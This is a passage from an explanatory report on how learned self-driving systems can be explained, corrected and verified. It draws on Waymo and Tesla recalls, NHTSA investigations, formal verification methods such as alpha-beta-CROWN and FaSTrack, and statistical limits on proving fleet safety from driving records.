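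But the edits have to be good. Manalu and colleagues threw out flawed images, such as ones that still showed the glow of a removed car's tail lights. On a Waymo, the lidar and radar data would have to be edited too. The log must also record which component gave each command. Without that record, an investigator looking at Motional's cyclist tests would have credited the planner with stops that the backup system made. A sentence that the car wrote at the time can suggest what to test, but investigators still have to run the test.

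A regulator has to judge how the system will behave in thousands of situations, so one convincing explanation is of little use. The regulator needs rates, such as how often the plan changes when the stated reason changes, measured on scenes that the developer didn't choose. With a concept layer, the regulator can also read the list of concepts before the car goes on the road and object to what is missing. CW-Net's lists include stop signs, traffic lights and pick-up zones, but not schools or areas the sensors can't see. Kenny and colleagues expect regulators to require explainable AI in self-driving cars, as some already do in other fields. AutoVLA's text could satisfy such a rule if it required only an explanation.

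## Can people correct a learned driver?

After an engineer finds out why a car made a mistake, it can take weeks to stop the rest of the fleet from repeating it. A person behind the wheel has a second or two to correct the same mistake. A remote assistant has longer, but only if the car can stop and wait for an answer.

### The driver behind the wheel

The driver of a Level 2 car can overrule the network by braking or turning the wheel, without understanding how it works. Noticing in time that the network is wrong is harder. In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, a 2019 meta-analysis of 129 experiments, Bo Zhang, Joost de Winter and colleagues found that people needed about 2.7 seconds on average to take over. They took longer if they were holding a phone or looking at something else.

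Many of those experiments used an alarm to tell people to take over, but a network that has missed a red light gives no alarm. Suppose the car is approaching the light at 50 km/h. To stop gently, at 2.5 m/s², it has to start braking 39 metres before the line. If it doesn't, the driver can still stop in time by braking at 6 m/s², which takes 16 metres. The car covers the 23 metres between those two points in about 1.6 seconds. A driver who waits to see that the car hasn't started braking, and then takes an average time to react, will run the light. A careful supervisor has to brake before it is clear that the car won't, and will sometimes brake when the car would have stopped by itself.

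Supervision also gets harder as the driving improves. Nvidia's 2016 steering network needed help about every five minutes, often enough to keep most people alert. When a system needs help only once in several months, its driver has very little reason to keep watching. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers, followed 14 people who drove about 12,000 miles with Tesla's Autopilot, a simpler system than the one Tesla now sells for city driving. The cars issued 3,858 warnings to pay attention, about one every three miles, according to results published in 2024. The drivers got better at responding before the warnings escalated, but they could respond with a quick tug on the wheel, which doesn't show that they were watching the road.

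In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into traffic violations by Tesla's supervised system, covering about 2.9 million cars. It began with 58 reports of violations such as running red lights and driving into oncoming lanes. The reports included 14 crashes and 23 injuries, and by December NHTSA had counted at least 80 violations. Some drivers complained that the car had given no warning of what it was about to do, and NHTSA set out to examine how much time drivers had to respond. Several of the red-light reports came from one junction in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla had taken action before the investigation opened.

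These counts can't show how often the network makes mistakes, because a driver who brakes in time may never file a complaint. Similarly, the backup system in Motional's test car hid the planner's inability to detect cyclists.

### A question for a remote assistant

On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car came towards a school bus that was picking up children in Austin, Texas. The bus was flashing its red lights and had extended two stop arms. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed what followed in its preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

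The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for the school bus. Three other cars then passed the bus. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed before an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo then drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, the car behind followed, and nobody was hit.

Because the car asked its question in plain words, investigators can see what it was unsure about. The recorded exchange shows that a person answered wrongly after the car stopped for the school bus and before it decided to drive on. A video alone would show only that the car stopped and then drove on too early, as Waymo's cars had done in the autumn of 2025 for a different reason. Waymo had since changed the software to prevent that. The wrong answer points to different repairs, such as giving agents a better view, training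 them differently or changing how the car uses their answers.

The readable question did not prevent the mistake, and its wording may have contributed. It combines two questions, whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are active, so "No" could answer either. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

A car doesn't have to treat such an answer as final. Suppose it estimates a probability p that the signals are active, and agents answer wrongly with probability e. After a "No", the probability that the signals are active is

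P(active | "No") = p·e / (p·e + (1 − p)(1 − e))

If agents are wrong 5 per cent of the time and the car's initial estimate that children are boarding was 50 per cent, a "No" lowers it to 5 per cent. If the initial estimate was 90 per cent, a "No" lowers it only to 32 per cent, and a chance of about one in three that children are boarding is a good reason to stay put and ask a second person. The NTSB's account doesn't cover how confident the car was. A system can make this calculation only if it has a separate estimate for the fact in question. A network that receives the answer as one more input may learn to follow it, much as the models that Winter and colleagues tested mostly accepted a false speed.

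Remote assistance also depends on the car detecting early enough that it needs help. In May 2026, Elliot Slade and his fiancée were in a Waymo near San Francisco when it drove into a closed freeway lane. Slade told a local television station that the car was going 70 mph towards what looked like trucks, that "no one was picking up", and that a passenger can't jump into the driver's seat (The Washington Times, 2026). At that speed a car covers more than 300 metres in ten seconds.

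### A fault that arrived with an update

The best-documented attempt to correct a driverless fleet concerns how Waymo's cars behaved around school buses. Waymo explained the original fault in a recall report, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars have a feature that keeps them from blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. On 20 August 2025, Waymo released software with a new method for predicting what other road users intend to do. With this method, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to clear the road.

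The feature had been in the software before without causing this behaviour. The fault came from the combination, so an engineer who checked either part alone could easily have missed it.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Waymo releases the software with the new prediction method |
| Mid-September | The release reaches the fleet broadly |
| 22 September | In the first known case, a car slows to 5 mph for a school bus and then proceeds |
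| October | Engineers looking into a rise in such events find the cause |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 30 October | Waymo decides to send out a fix ahead of its normal release schedule |
| 5–17 November | The fix reaches all affected cars in stages |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 vehicles |
| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens a query into whether the fix was adequate |

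*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (NHTSA, 2025) describes the media report from Atlanta that led NHTSA to act. A Waymo came out of a side street beside a stopped bus and waited at first. It then drove round the front of the bus, close to students who were getting off, and down the whole of its left side. This happened on 22 September, the same date as the case in Waymo's chronology, but they may be different incidents, because the car in Waymo's account slowed without stopping.

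By late November, the Austin school district had documented 19 incidents and had asked Waymo to stop operating at the times when buses pick up and drop off children. Tanya Topka, who heads NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it would comply, whether it had a fix and whether it planned a recall (Topka, 2025, in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). The district wrote in its letter that in one incident the car passed the bus "while the student was still in the road" (Michigan Public, 2025). Waymo linked the fault to 12 traffic citations, the last on 14 November, and to no collisions.

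Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo said it believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers at this task. That isn't a very high standard, since five human drivers passed the bus in Austin on 12 January, four of them before the Waymo did. The district told NHTSA about five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated its software, though some of those cars may not have had the fix yet.

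A year later, NHTSA opened its query into 2,895 vehicles because most of the incidents it had identified came after 17 November 2025, when Waymo said every affected car had the fix (*US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, Claims Journal, 2026). NHTSA will examine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements around school buses and had received no citations since March (*La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*, St-Pierre, 2026).

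Neither side's evidence shows how well the fix worked. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months, and the period since then includes up to nine months of school. Even if the rate of incidents had fallen by two thirds, most of them could still have come after the fix. The rate could be calculated from the totals, but NHTSA's filing marks those as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Waymo's reply has a similar weakness, because a car gets a citation only if a camera or police officer catches it and somebody writes the ticket. The later incidents do show that the fix didn't end the behaviour. The one on 12 January had at least one cause, the agent's answer, that the fix did not address.

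The case is partly encouraging for readable designs. Waymo's engineers identified the car's wrong conclusion within about a month of the first known event. The remedy was also easy to state as a change of priority, which a rulebook would show explicitly. The car must stay still for a school bus with its lights flashing or its stop arm out, even if that means not clearing the way for another vehicle. But finding one cause of a behaviour doesn't rule out others.

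### Switching off a rule, or a habit

Tesla had a much easier repair to make in January 2022, when it recalled 53,822 cars because they could roll through stop signs. Programmers had written this behaviour into the software as a setting. According to Tesla's recall report, NHTSA 22V-037, a car could roll through an all-way stop if the driver had switched the function on and the car was approaching at less than 5.6 mph (9 km/h) on roads with speed limits of 30 mph or lower. The system also had to have enough visibility and detect no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists near the junction. Otherwise, the car came to a full stop.

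After meetings with NHTSA, Tesla disabled the function with a software update. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries that the function had caused. The case shows that a readable rule can still be a bad one, but because this rule was written down and described something illegal, NHTSA didn't need evidence of harm.

A network that has learned to roll through stop signs from human drivers has no such setting. Urmson predicts that developers will end up patching one such copied habit after another. They can remove rolling stops from the recordings, penalise them in training, or, as Aurora does, let a written rule override the learned ranking. Editing the network's internal features is less promising, because engineers often can't tell what a feature does.

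A repair to written code is also easier to confirm than a repair to a learned habit. An engineer can read the code and establish that the car never reaches the instruction to roll through a stop sign. With a learned habit, the engineer can only test the new network at many stop signs and count how often the car still rolls through. A written rule that overrides the network restores some of that certainty, as long as the car detects the sign.

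### Retraining, and what else it changes

Retraining on corrected examples usually goes something like this:

1. Engineers search the fleet's recordings for situations like the one that went wrong, including some that the car handled well.
2. They decide what the car should have done in each. The answer can come from a human driver, from a path that a program has checked, or from a reward.
3. They continue training the network on these examples, mixed with older ones.
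4. They compare the new version with the old one before releasing it.

The older examples are there because every behaviour of the network depends on the same weights. Suppose the engineers want the car to wait longer for school buses, and L_bus is the network's error on their corrected examples. Each training step moves the weights w a short distance in the direction that reduces this error:

w ← w − η∇L_bus

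Here ∇L_bus is the gradient, which lists how strongly the error responds to each weight, and η is the step size. The same step changes the error on any other behaviour, such as moving aside for an ambulance, by approximately

ΔL_other ≈ −η·(∇L_other · ∇L_bus)

The dot stands for multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. If the sum is positive, both behaviours improve, but if it is negative, the repair makes the other behaviour worse. For example, a network with only two weights might have gradients of (2, −1) for the school bus and (1, 3) for the ambulance. The sum is −1, and a step of 0.01 lowers the error for the bus by 0.05 but raises the error for the ambulance by 0.01. In a network with millions of weights, nobody can work out all these side effects by inspection. Mixing old examples into the training corrects for them, but only for behaviours that the mix includes.

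The safety training that Zhang and colleagues tested may have had a side effect of this kind, since it helped their planner in easy scenarios but made it slightly worse in all the harder ones.

Developers use regression testing to look for such damage. They keep a large collection of situations, run every new version through all of them and compare the results with the previous version's. This works well for faults that are common in the collection but can miss rare ones. If a new version drives past a stopped school bus once in 1,000 encounters, a test with 500 bus scenes has a 61 per cent chance of missing the fault (0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61). The chance falls to 5 per cent with 3,000 scenes. The scenes also have to be realistic. Waymo's fault depended on what the software predicted other vehicles would do, so a test with an unrealistic bus might never have triggered it.

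A readable intermediate result can make the test more sensitive. Suppose the car wrongly concludes that it is blocking the bus in 1 encounter out of 50, but usually stays where it is for some other reason. A test that only records whether the car drove past will probably find nothing in 500 scenes, while one that also records the conclusion will find about ten cases. If the conclusion exists only as a pattern in a latent state, engineers have to find that pattern and then check that it still means the same thing after retraining.

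The last test of a fix is driving on public roads. Waymo released its fix in stages, which limits the harm a bad release can do, but rare faults take longer to appear when few cars have the new software. The fleet was driving about two million miles a week in October 2025, according to NHTSA, and Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault over about seven weeks, or roughly one per 1.2 million miles. At that rate, a tenth of the fleet would have taken around six weeks to receive one citation, although Waymo's own monitoring can find events that don't lead to a citation, as it did with the first event.

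Once developers have a working fix, they can correct thousands of cars in days, which nobody can do with human drivers, but the same process also spread the fault to those cars.

### Keeping the car away from the problem

While engineers work on a fix, the company can keep its cars out of situations they handle badly. It can do this without understanding the network, as long as it can describe where or when the fault is likely to appear.

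On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo on a road with a 40 mph limit detected floodwater that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The system detected the hazard but responded wrongly, which makes this a more serious version of Elluswamy's puddle example. Waymo restricted its service the same day, using weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars off fast roads that were likely to flood. It later recalled 3,791 vehicles. In May, NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) listed the permanent remedy as still under development, so the restriction was the only correction for at least several weeks.

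The fault with construction zones took longer to correct. On 11 and 19 April, six Waymos in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps and into planned freeway works. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars recognised and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones into closed lanes. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two causes, which may have occurred together: the system failed to recognise the construction zone, or it gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. The second cause resembles the school bus fault, in which one reasonable aim also overrode a more important one.

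Waymo restricted freeway driving again and recalled 3,871 vehicles. On 16 June it began sending the cars new software meant to recognise construction zones better, rank them above other freeway hazards and slow the car if it might be in one. Waymo also made more remote assistance available for cars that enter a zone anyway. Freeway driving resumed from 25 June.

Between 1 October and 6 November, Waymo's cars were involved in eight more incidents with closed freeway lanes. Waymo updated the software on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to such lanes, but three days later three more cars entered lanes that cones marked as closed (Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*). There were no collisions or injuries.

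From 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways. A spokesperson pointed out that the latest incidents had happened despite the restrictions and corrective actions that followed the incidents in May, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. In one of the latest incidents, a car tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. Waymo also paused freeway driving in its other markets, as Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reported. On 19 November it filed a recall covering 4,488 vehicles, apparently its whole fleet. The interim remedy was to keep them off freeways.

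A restriction protects people at once, but it also makes a fix harder to test, because cars that stay off freeways can't demonstrate there that they now recognise closed lanes. California's order covers testing driverless cars as well as carrying passengers, and it remains in force until Waymo shows that its corrections work. Waymo will presumably have to do that with simulation, closed tracks or cars with a person at the wheel. Waymo was satisfied with the June fix before it returned to the freeways, so a regulator has reason to ask for stronger evidence this time, including tests on closures that Waymo didn't choose.

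Restrictions also work better for faults that occur in predictable places or at predictable times. Freeways are on the map, and floods can be forecast. Waymo filed a second recall on 19 November, for cars that failed to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand (Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). An officer can step into almost any junction, so no map could be used to keep the cars away, and Waymo had apparently already fixed that fault in software. School buses are only partly predictable, because they stop on ordinary streets but keep to a timetable. The Austin district's request to keep the cars away at pick-up and drop-off times would have worked even if nobody had known why the cars were passing the buses.

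## What proof costs in speed, traffic flow and computation

Tests cover only a sample of the situations a driving network can meet, so a network that waits in 3,000 school bus scenes may still drive past the bus in the next one. Formal verification covers a whole set of situations. Engineers describe a set of inputs mathematically, and a program calculates limits that the network's output can't exceed for any input in the set. If every output within those limits is safe, the network is safe on the whole set, including inputs that nobody has tried. So far this works for small networks and narrow sets. Developers who want a proof usually have to accept simpler driving, longer gaps in traffic or a lot of computing time.

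### Bounds on what a network can do

A neural network is a long chain of simple operations, so a verifier can take a range of inputs and calculate the range of possible outputs one step at a time. The most common operation after multiplying and adding is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into 0. Suppose two units in a network both compute ReLU(x), and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0. But if x is between 0 and 1, a verifier that tracks only the range of each unit's output must allow for one unit outputting 1 while the other outputs 0, so it calculates that the difference is between −1 and 1. If overestimates like this build up through a steering network, the final range may run from full left to full right, which is correct but doesn't rule out any steering angle.

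Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain how a leading verifier gets tighter bounds. It encloses each unit's output between two straight lines instead of two fixed numbers, so it keeps track of how the output depends on x. For x between 0 and 1, both lines are simply x, and x − x = 0. If x can be negative or positive, anywhere from ℓ to u, the lines are

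αx ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ u(x − ℓ)/(u − ℓ)

where α can be any number from 0 to 1. For x between −1 and 1, with α = ½, the lower line is x/2 and the upper one is x/2 + ½. The difference between the two units then lies between −½ and ½, half as wide as the bound from plain ranges. To do better, the verifier can cut the range at 0. ReLU is a straight line on each side of the cut, and the bound shrinks to exactly 0.

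One pass of this calculation takes about as long as one backward pass in training, but the computation grows quickly when the input ranges are cut into pieces. Halving the range of each of 20 unknown inputs makes about a million pieces, and even a tiny colour image of 84 by 28 pixels has 7,056 inputs. Larger networks are harder to verify because every unit whose input could be positive or negative loosens the bound, and working through n such units case by case can take 2ⁿ cases. A graphics chip can process tens of thousands of pieces at once, but if the verifier still runs out of time, it returns "unknown" and the engineers learn nothing about whether the network is safe.

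### Every strength of fog

In *Testing Between the Test Cases*, Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026) avoided most of this computation by describing bad visibility with a single number. They used the CARLA simulator and a car with one camera. The car drove at a constant 20 mph (32 km/h), so the network only had to steer. The two roads were a highway loop and an urban arterial with tighter corners. For each road, they trained a large network and then two smaller ones to copy it, one in clear weather only and the other in clear weather, fog, night and low sun. The four smaller networks had between 5,152 and 101,888 ReLU units.

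At a series of positions along each road, the team rendered the same view twice, once clear and once in, say, fog. They then blended the two images:

x(s) = x_clear + s·(x_fog − x_clear), with s from 0 to 1

The verifier divided the range of s into 16 pieces and calculated, for each piece, how far the network's steering could differ from its steering in clear weather. With only four pieces, one of the bounds exceeded the limit by 7 per cent.

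A bound on the steering in one image doesn't show whether the car stays in its lane. For that step, Ghalan and colleagues used a simple model of a car's motion. If the steering is off by an angle Δδ for T seconds, a car with speed v and wheelbase L drifts sideways by

y = v²T²·Δδ / (2L)

The car had 0.67 metres to spare on each side. With T = 1.85 seconds, it could tolerate a steering error of about 0.84 degrees. The team had fitted T on the highway, using the errors at which cars began to leave the lane, and reused the value on the arterial road. They compared the average error along the whole route with the 0.84-degree limit, because applying a limit to the worst frame had ruled out networks that drove well.

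The verification allows the strength of the fog to differ at each position. The arterial road had 133 positions, so trying just ten strengths at each would mean 10¹³³ combinations. The bound covers all of them, and computing it takes a few minutes on one graphics chip, about as long as running a single test drive in the simulator.

Clear weather is the reference, which leaves 12 combinations of network, road and weather. The verifier's verdict matched the simulated driving in ten of them. In the other two, the network trained in all conditions drove the arterial safely in fog and at night, but the verifier did not certify it because it found patterns of changing fog or darkness that pushed the average error to about 1.2 times the limit. The simulator's fog is the same everywhere, so no test drive would have included such a pattern. Real fog does vary along a road, though it wouldn't be at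 the worst possible density at every bend.

The arterial network trained only in clear weather had an average error of 0.69 times the limit in full-strength fog and 0.37 times the limit in full-strength low sun, so a check of the rendered images alone would have passed it in both conditions. At intermediate strengths, the error reached 1.01 times the limit at 41 per cent fog and 1.87 times at 60 per cent low sun, which shows that testing only the two ends of a range can miss the worst point within it.

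Ghalan and colleagues also use these intermediate peaks to explain why the car left its lane on every lap in fog and low sun, but the car drove at full strength, where the calculated error was within the limit. The averaging is a more likely cause. If the steering were off by ten times the limit at two neighbouring positions, the car could drift about 5 metres in the 1.6 seconds between them, but the average over 133 positions would rise by only 0.15 of the limit. The fog result of 1.01 is also so close to the limit that using 1.83 seconds for T instead of 1.85 would bring it back under. Driving the car at the intermediate strengths would be the obvious test, but nobody has done this yet.

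The certificate also guarantees only a limit on how much the weather changes the steering, which may have been poor to begin with. One network was certified for low sun on the arterial, yet it used up the entire 0.67 metres when it drove there. The bounds on the images are proven, but whether the car will stay in its lane is a prediction that depends on a fitted constant.

### No formula for a pedestrian

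Even fog was hard to define. The team first tried a physical formula that reproduced the look of the simulator's fog quite well, but the network reacted far more strongly to the formula's fog than to the simulator's. Photographs of real streets in good and bad weather came from separate drives, so they differed in viewpoint as well as weather. Rain has a random element that a blend of two images can't represent.

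People would most like to prove that the car brakes whenever a pedestrian is in its path. The proof would need a definition of all camera images that show a pedestrian, including people who are crouching, carrying a mattress or half hidden by a van, and no such definition exists. The usual substitute is to start from one photograph and let every pixel change by a small amount. A verifier may prove that the car brakes for all of these images, but if the pedestrian takes one step to the left, many pixels change a lot and the new image is outside the set. A set wide enough to include that step would also include images that no camera could produce, and the network would probably fail on some of them. Engineers could use a trained detector as the definition, but the proof would then cover only what the detector recognises as a pedestrian.

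Controllers that receive positions and speeds, rather than camera images, are much easier to verify. *From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026) notes that these controllers usually have only a few layers, and that few studies handle camera images directly. But a proof for such a controller, like the one for RSS, covers only the objects that the perception system has detected.

Safety is also harder to prove over longer drives. A verifier can feed the range of possible positions after one step into the next step, but *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study on drug delivery, explains that this method works only for a limited time ahead because overestimates of the range accumulate. Engineers can instead look for a set of safe states that the system never leaves once inside. RSS has a proof of this form because its formula is so simple. Nobody has one for a large network that drives from camera images, and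 Guan and colleagues describe formal verification of such policies as much less developed than benchmarking.

### Giving up performance for a proof

Some methods simplify the driver to make a proof possible. Reachability analysis calculates every state that a car could get into, given its controls and disturbances such as wind. This is too slow for a car that replans many times a second, so *FaSTrack* (Herbert, Chen and colleagues, 2017) does the slow calculation before the drive. Its planner works with a very simple model of the car, and the calculation finds the furthest that the real car could stray from that model, whatever the planner does and for any wind within stated limits. During the drive, the planner enlarges every obstacle by that distance, and a stored table supplies the controls that keep the real car within that distance of the model.

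In the longer version of *FaSTrack*, Chen, Herbert and colleagues (2021) calculated a guaranteed limit on how far a simulated car could stray from its planned path. The car had five changing quantities: two for position, and one each for heading, speed and turn rate. The calculation used a grid of about 55 million points and took 23 hours on a desktop computer, which they describe as the limit of what the method can handle. A sixth quantity with 40 grid values would have needed 40 times as many points, or more than five weeks at the same rate. During the drive, each plan took 66 milliseconds to compute and the controls took 2. The guaranteed margin was 0.065 in the simulation's units, the distance the car covers in 0.65 seconds. The error stayed below 0.05 in the simulated drive, so the planner was avoiding some gaps that the car would have fitted through. The obstacles were stationary. Computers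 are faster now, but each added quantity still multiplies the size of the grid.

Another option is to replace the trained network with a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the inputs that ends in an action. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, trained trees to copy networks, giving the most weight to situations in which a wrong action is costly. These results are history by now, but they remain a clear measurement of the price:

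| Task | Size of tree | Network's score | Tree's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video game Pong | 769 nodes | 21 | 21 |
| Simulated running robot | 9,757 nodes | 4,189 | 4,014 |

The tree lost no performance at Pong and about 4 per cent on the robot. It was also much easier to verify. For the Pong tree, it took under 3 seconds per situation to calculate how far an input could change before the action changed. The same calculation for a neural network trained on Pong took between 12 seconds and 11 minutes in four situations and had not finished after an hour in the fifth.

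In a simplified version of Pong, a 31-node decision tree played perfectly in every test game, but a verifier found a starting position from which the tree would miss the ball. Bastani and colleagues added one question to the tree and proved that the new version never loses. A similar proof would be useful for a car, but this one relied on giving the tree the ball's position and speed and on knowing the game's physics completely. The proof also doesn't cover the neural network that the tree copied, so the tree itself would have to control the car.

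A tree can be hard to read even when its properties can be proved. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that people can't work through a deep tree themselves. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026), trees with at most 15 questions on any path had about 1,800 possible endings. A crash investigator could follow the questions behind one decision, but a regulator approving the tree in advance would have to review all the possible endings.

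Decision trees have had little testing as driving policies. *ADRD* (2025) used a language model to write and revise decision trees for driving, which beat reinforcement learning in a simple highway simulator. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) suggests using a neural network for perception and a tree as the safety layer for path planning. This would make the planning easier to verify, but not the perception.

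Ghalan and colleagues kept the neural network but made it smaller. On the highway in clear weather, 5,152 units were enough, compared with about 107,000 in the large network it copied. On the arterial, the version for all conditions needed 101,888 units, nearly as many as the large network. In fog on that road, it drifted by up to 59 centimetres, compared with about 50 for the large network. Sixteen more networks trained for the same job all failed a stricter driving test. The large network, the biggest in the study, is similar in layout and size to the one Nvidia used in 2016, which could only steer.

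### Safe gaps and full roads

A provably safe following distance takes almost no computing, but it uses up road. If every car is L metres long and keeps a gap of d metres at a speed of v metres per second, the number of cars that pass a point in an hour is

q = 3,600·v / (d + L)

At 20 m/s, the RSS formula gave a gap of about 63 metres for the slower follower and about 24 metres for the quicker one, which responds sooner and brakes harder. With 5-metre cars, a lane can carry about 1,065 vehicles an hour in the first case and 2,490 in the second. The assumption about the car in front matters as well:

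| Hardest braking assumed for the car in front | Slower follower | Quicker follower |
|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s² | 1,065 per hour | 2,490 per hour |
| 12.6 m/s² (the Porsche) | 940 | 1,890 |
| Stops instantly | 780 | 1,340 |

Drivers who keep the commonly taught two-second gap would get about 1,600 cars per hour through a lane. The quicker follower would exceed that even if every car ahead could brake as hard as the Porsche, while the slower one would fall well below it even under the mildest assumption. A provable gap therefore doesn't have to slow traffic down. Better brakes and faster software can recover most of the lost capacity, though passengers would have to accept harder braking when something goes wrong.

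Uncertain perception removes some of that capacity. Wang and Wei (2018), in *Safe Driving Capacity of Autonomous Vehicles*, calculated that even small perception errors make a large difference to how many cars fit on a road if each must keep a safe gap. Suppose a car can measure the speed of the car in front only to within 5 per cent. To be safe, it has to assume 19 m/s when the true speed is 20 m/s. The quicker follower's gap then grows by 2.4 metres, and the lane loses about 8 per cent of its capacity.

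Changing lanes is harder than following. A slower follower that wants to join a lane needs 63 metres in front of it and 63 behind, or a gap of about 130 metres including its own length. If every car in that lane keeps the minimum distance, no such gap appears. When Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues designed RSS, they warned that overly defensive driving would block traffic. *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* (2020) turns their warning into a sixth rule, that a car should not wait forever for a perfect gap. The car has to move in a little assertively and rely on the others to make room. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2019), in *A Negotiation-based Right-of-way Assignment Strategy to Ensure Traffic Safety and Efficiency*, proposed that cars negotiate who goes first, and reported noticeably more successful lane changes than under RSS. However, most cars on a road with human drivers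 can't negotiate this way.

### The price of readable parts

Parts that people can read, such as maps and predictions of movement, can slow a planner down, and how much depends on whether the plan has to use them. *PARA-Drive* (Weng, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2024) rearranged UniAD, a planner in which some parts wait for the results of others, so that mapping, prediction of movement and planning run side by side from the same learned features. The new planner ran 2.77 times as fast as UniAD, and its paths were on average 0.56 metres from the human driver's, compared with 0.83 metres for UniAD.

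Weng and colleagues write that the speed came without compromising interpretability, but they measured it with the readable parts switched off. Engineers can switch them on for a display or a safety check, or run them less often than the planner, but either option loses some of the speed gain. The planner never receives their output, so they are for display only, like openpilot's lane lines. The readable parts did help in training. When the team removed the task of predicting which areas would be occupied, the collision rate rose from 0.20 to 0.64 per cent. This weaker sort of readability seems to involve no trade-off with good driving.

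The same paper reports a test of the stronger kind, in which the planner could not use the shared features and received only the predicted boxes around other road users. Its average error was 1.10 metres and its collision rate 0.97 per cent. When it instead received the unreadable features from the same prediction part, the figures were 0.54 metres and 0.14 per cent. Limiting the planner to information people can read therefore seems to make its plans much worse. The comparison probably overstates this effect, because the boxes contained no map and the features may have carried some information about the road. All of these tests were also open-loop and used nuScenes, where a network without cameras can score well.

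Kenny and colleagues' concept layer is more encouraging because it hardly changed the driving, though its concepts were often wrong. A fair test would compare two planners in closed loop, both given a full readable description of objects, map and hidden areas, with one also given the features.

A runtime check has smaller drawbacks than either a fully readable planner or a formal proof, because it leaves the network unchanged. Guan and colleagues note that developers can add one without giving up end-to-end learning. The guard on TransFuser v6 did not lower the overall driving score, whereas the older SafetyNet made the car drive too passively more often. Such false alarms are the main drawback, since the arithmetic takes very little time. The check is also the easiest part of the car to prove correct. An engineer can prove that a small program rejects every path that breaks the RSS distance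 to a listed object, however large the network that proposed the path. Making that program stricter means the car uses more road space and the ride is less comfortable.

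## Can a driving record stand in for inspection?

Human drivers get a licence without anyone inspecting how their minds work. An examiner watches them drive for half an hour or so, and after that the authorities mostly go by results. If a driverless fleet injures far fewer people per mile than human drivers do, it may seem odd to hold it back because engineers can't read its latent state. Jonathan Adkins, head of the Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA), which represents US state road-safety offices, argues for judging by results. In a statement quoted by Smart Cities Dive, Adkins says consistent data over millions of miles should count for more than "a single viral video". In GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, Adkins adds that people expect driverless cars to be flawless while "quietly accepting" the deaths that human drivers cause.

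A half-hour driving test is enough for a human learner because we know a lot about how people who can handle one street will handle the next. We know much less about how a network generalises. Human mistakes are also spread over millions of drivers, whereas every car in a fleet can make the same mistake on the same day. So a fleet's record has to provide more evidence than a learner's test does, and it covers only the software that produced it, on the roads where the cars drove.

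### Miles without a death

Deaths are the outcome people care about most, and they are rare per mile. Suppose a fleet has driven n miles without a fatal crash and its true fatal crash rate is λ per mile. If crashes happen independently, the chance of seeing none in n miles is e^(−λn). This falls to 5 per cent when λn = −ln 0.05, or about 3, so the 95 per cent upper bound on the rate is about 3/n.

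In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far a fleet would have to drive to show that it was no more deadly than human drivers. With a US death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, it would need 275 million miles without a death, which would take a hundred cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 mph. Measuring the fleet's death rate to within 20 per cent would take about 8.8 billion miles, over which a fleet as deadly as human drivers would have about 96 deaths. The US rate has stayed between about 1.1 and 1.4 since 2014, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). At 1.2, roughly the figure for 2024, the fleet would need 250 million miles without a death.

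Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, so it has only just reached that distance. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), provides a closer comparison than the national rate, which includes freeways and country roads and counts deaths instead of vehicles in fatal crashes. In the four urban areas where Waymo operated from 2021 to 2024, human drivers were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times in 222 billion miles off the freeways, or 2.2 times per 100 million miles. Waymo had no fatal crashes in its 50 million miles, which gives an upper bound of 6 per 100 million, nearly three times the human rate. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have had a one in three chance of driving that far without a fatal crash.

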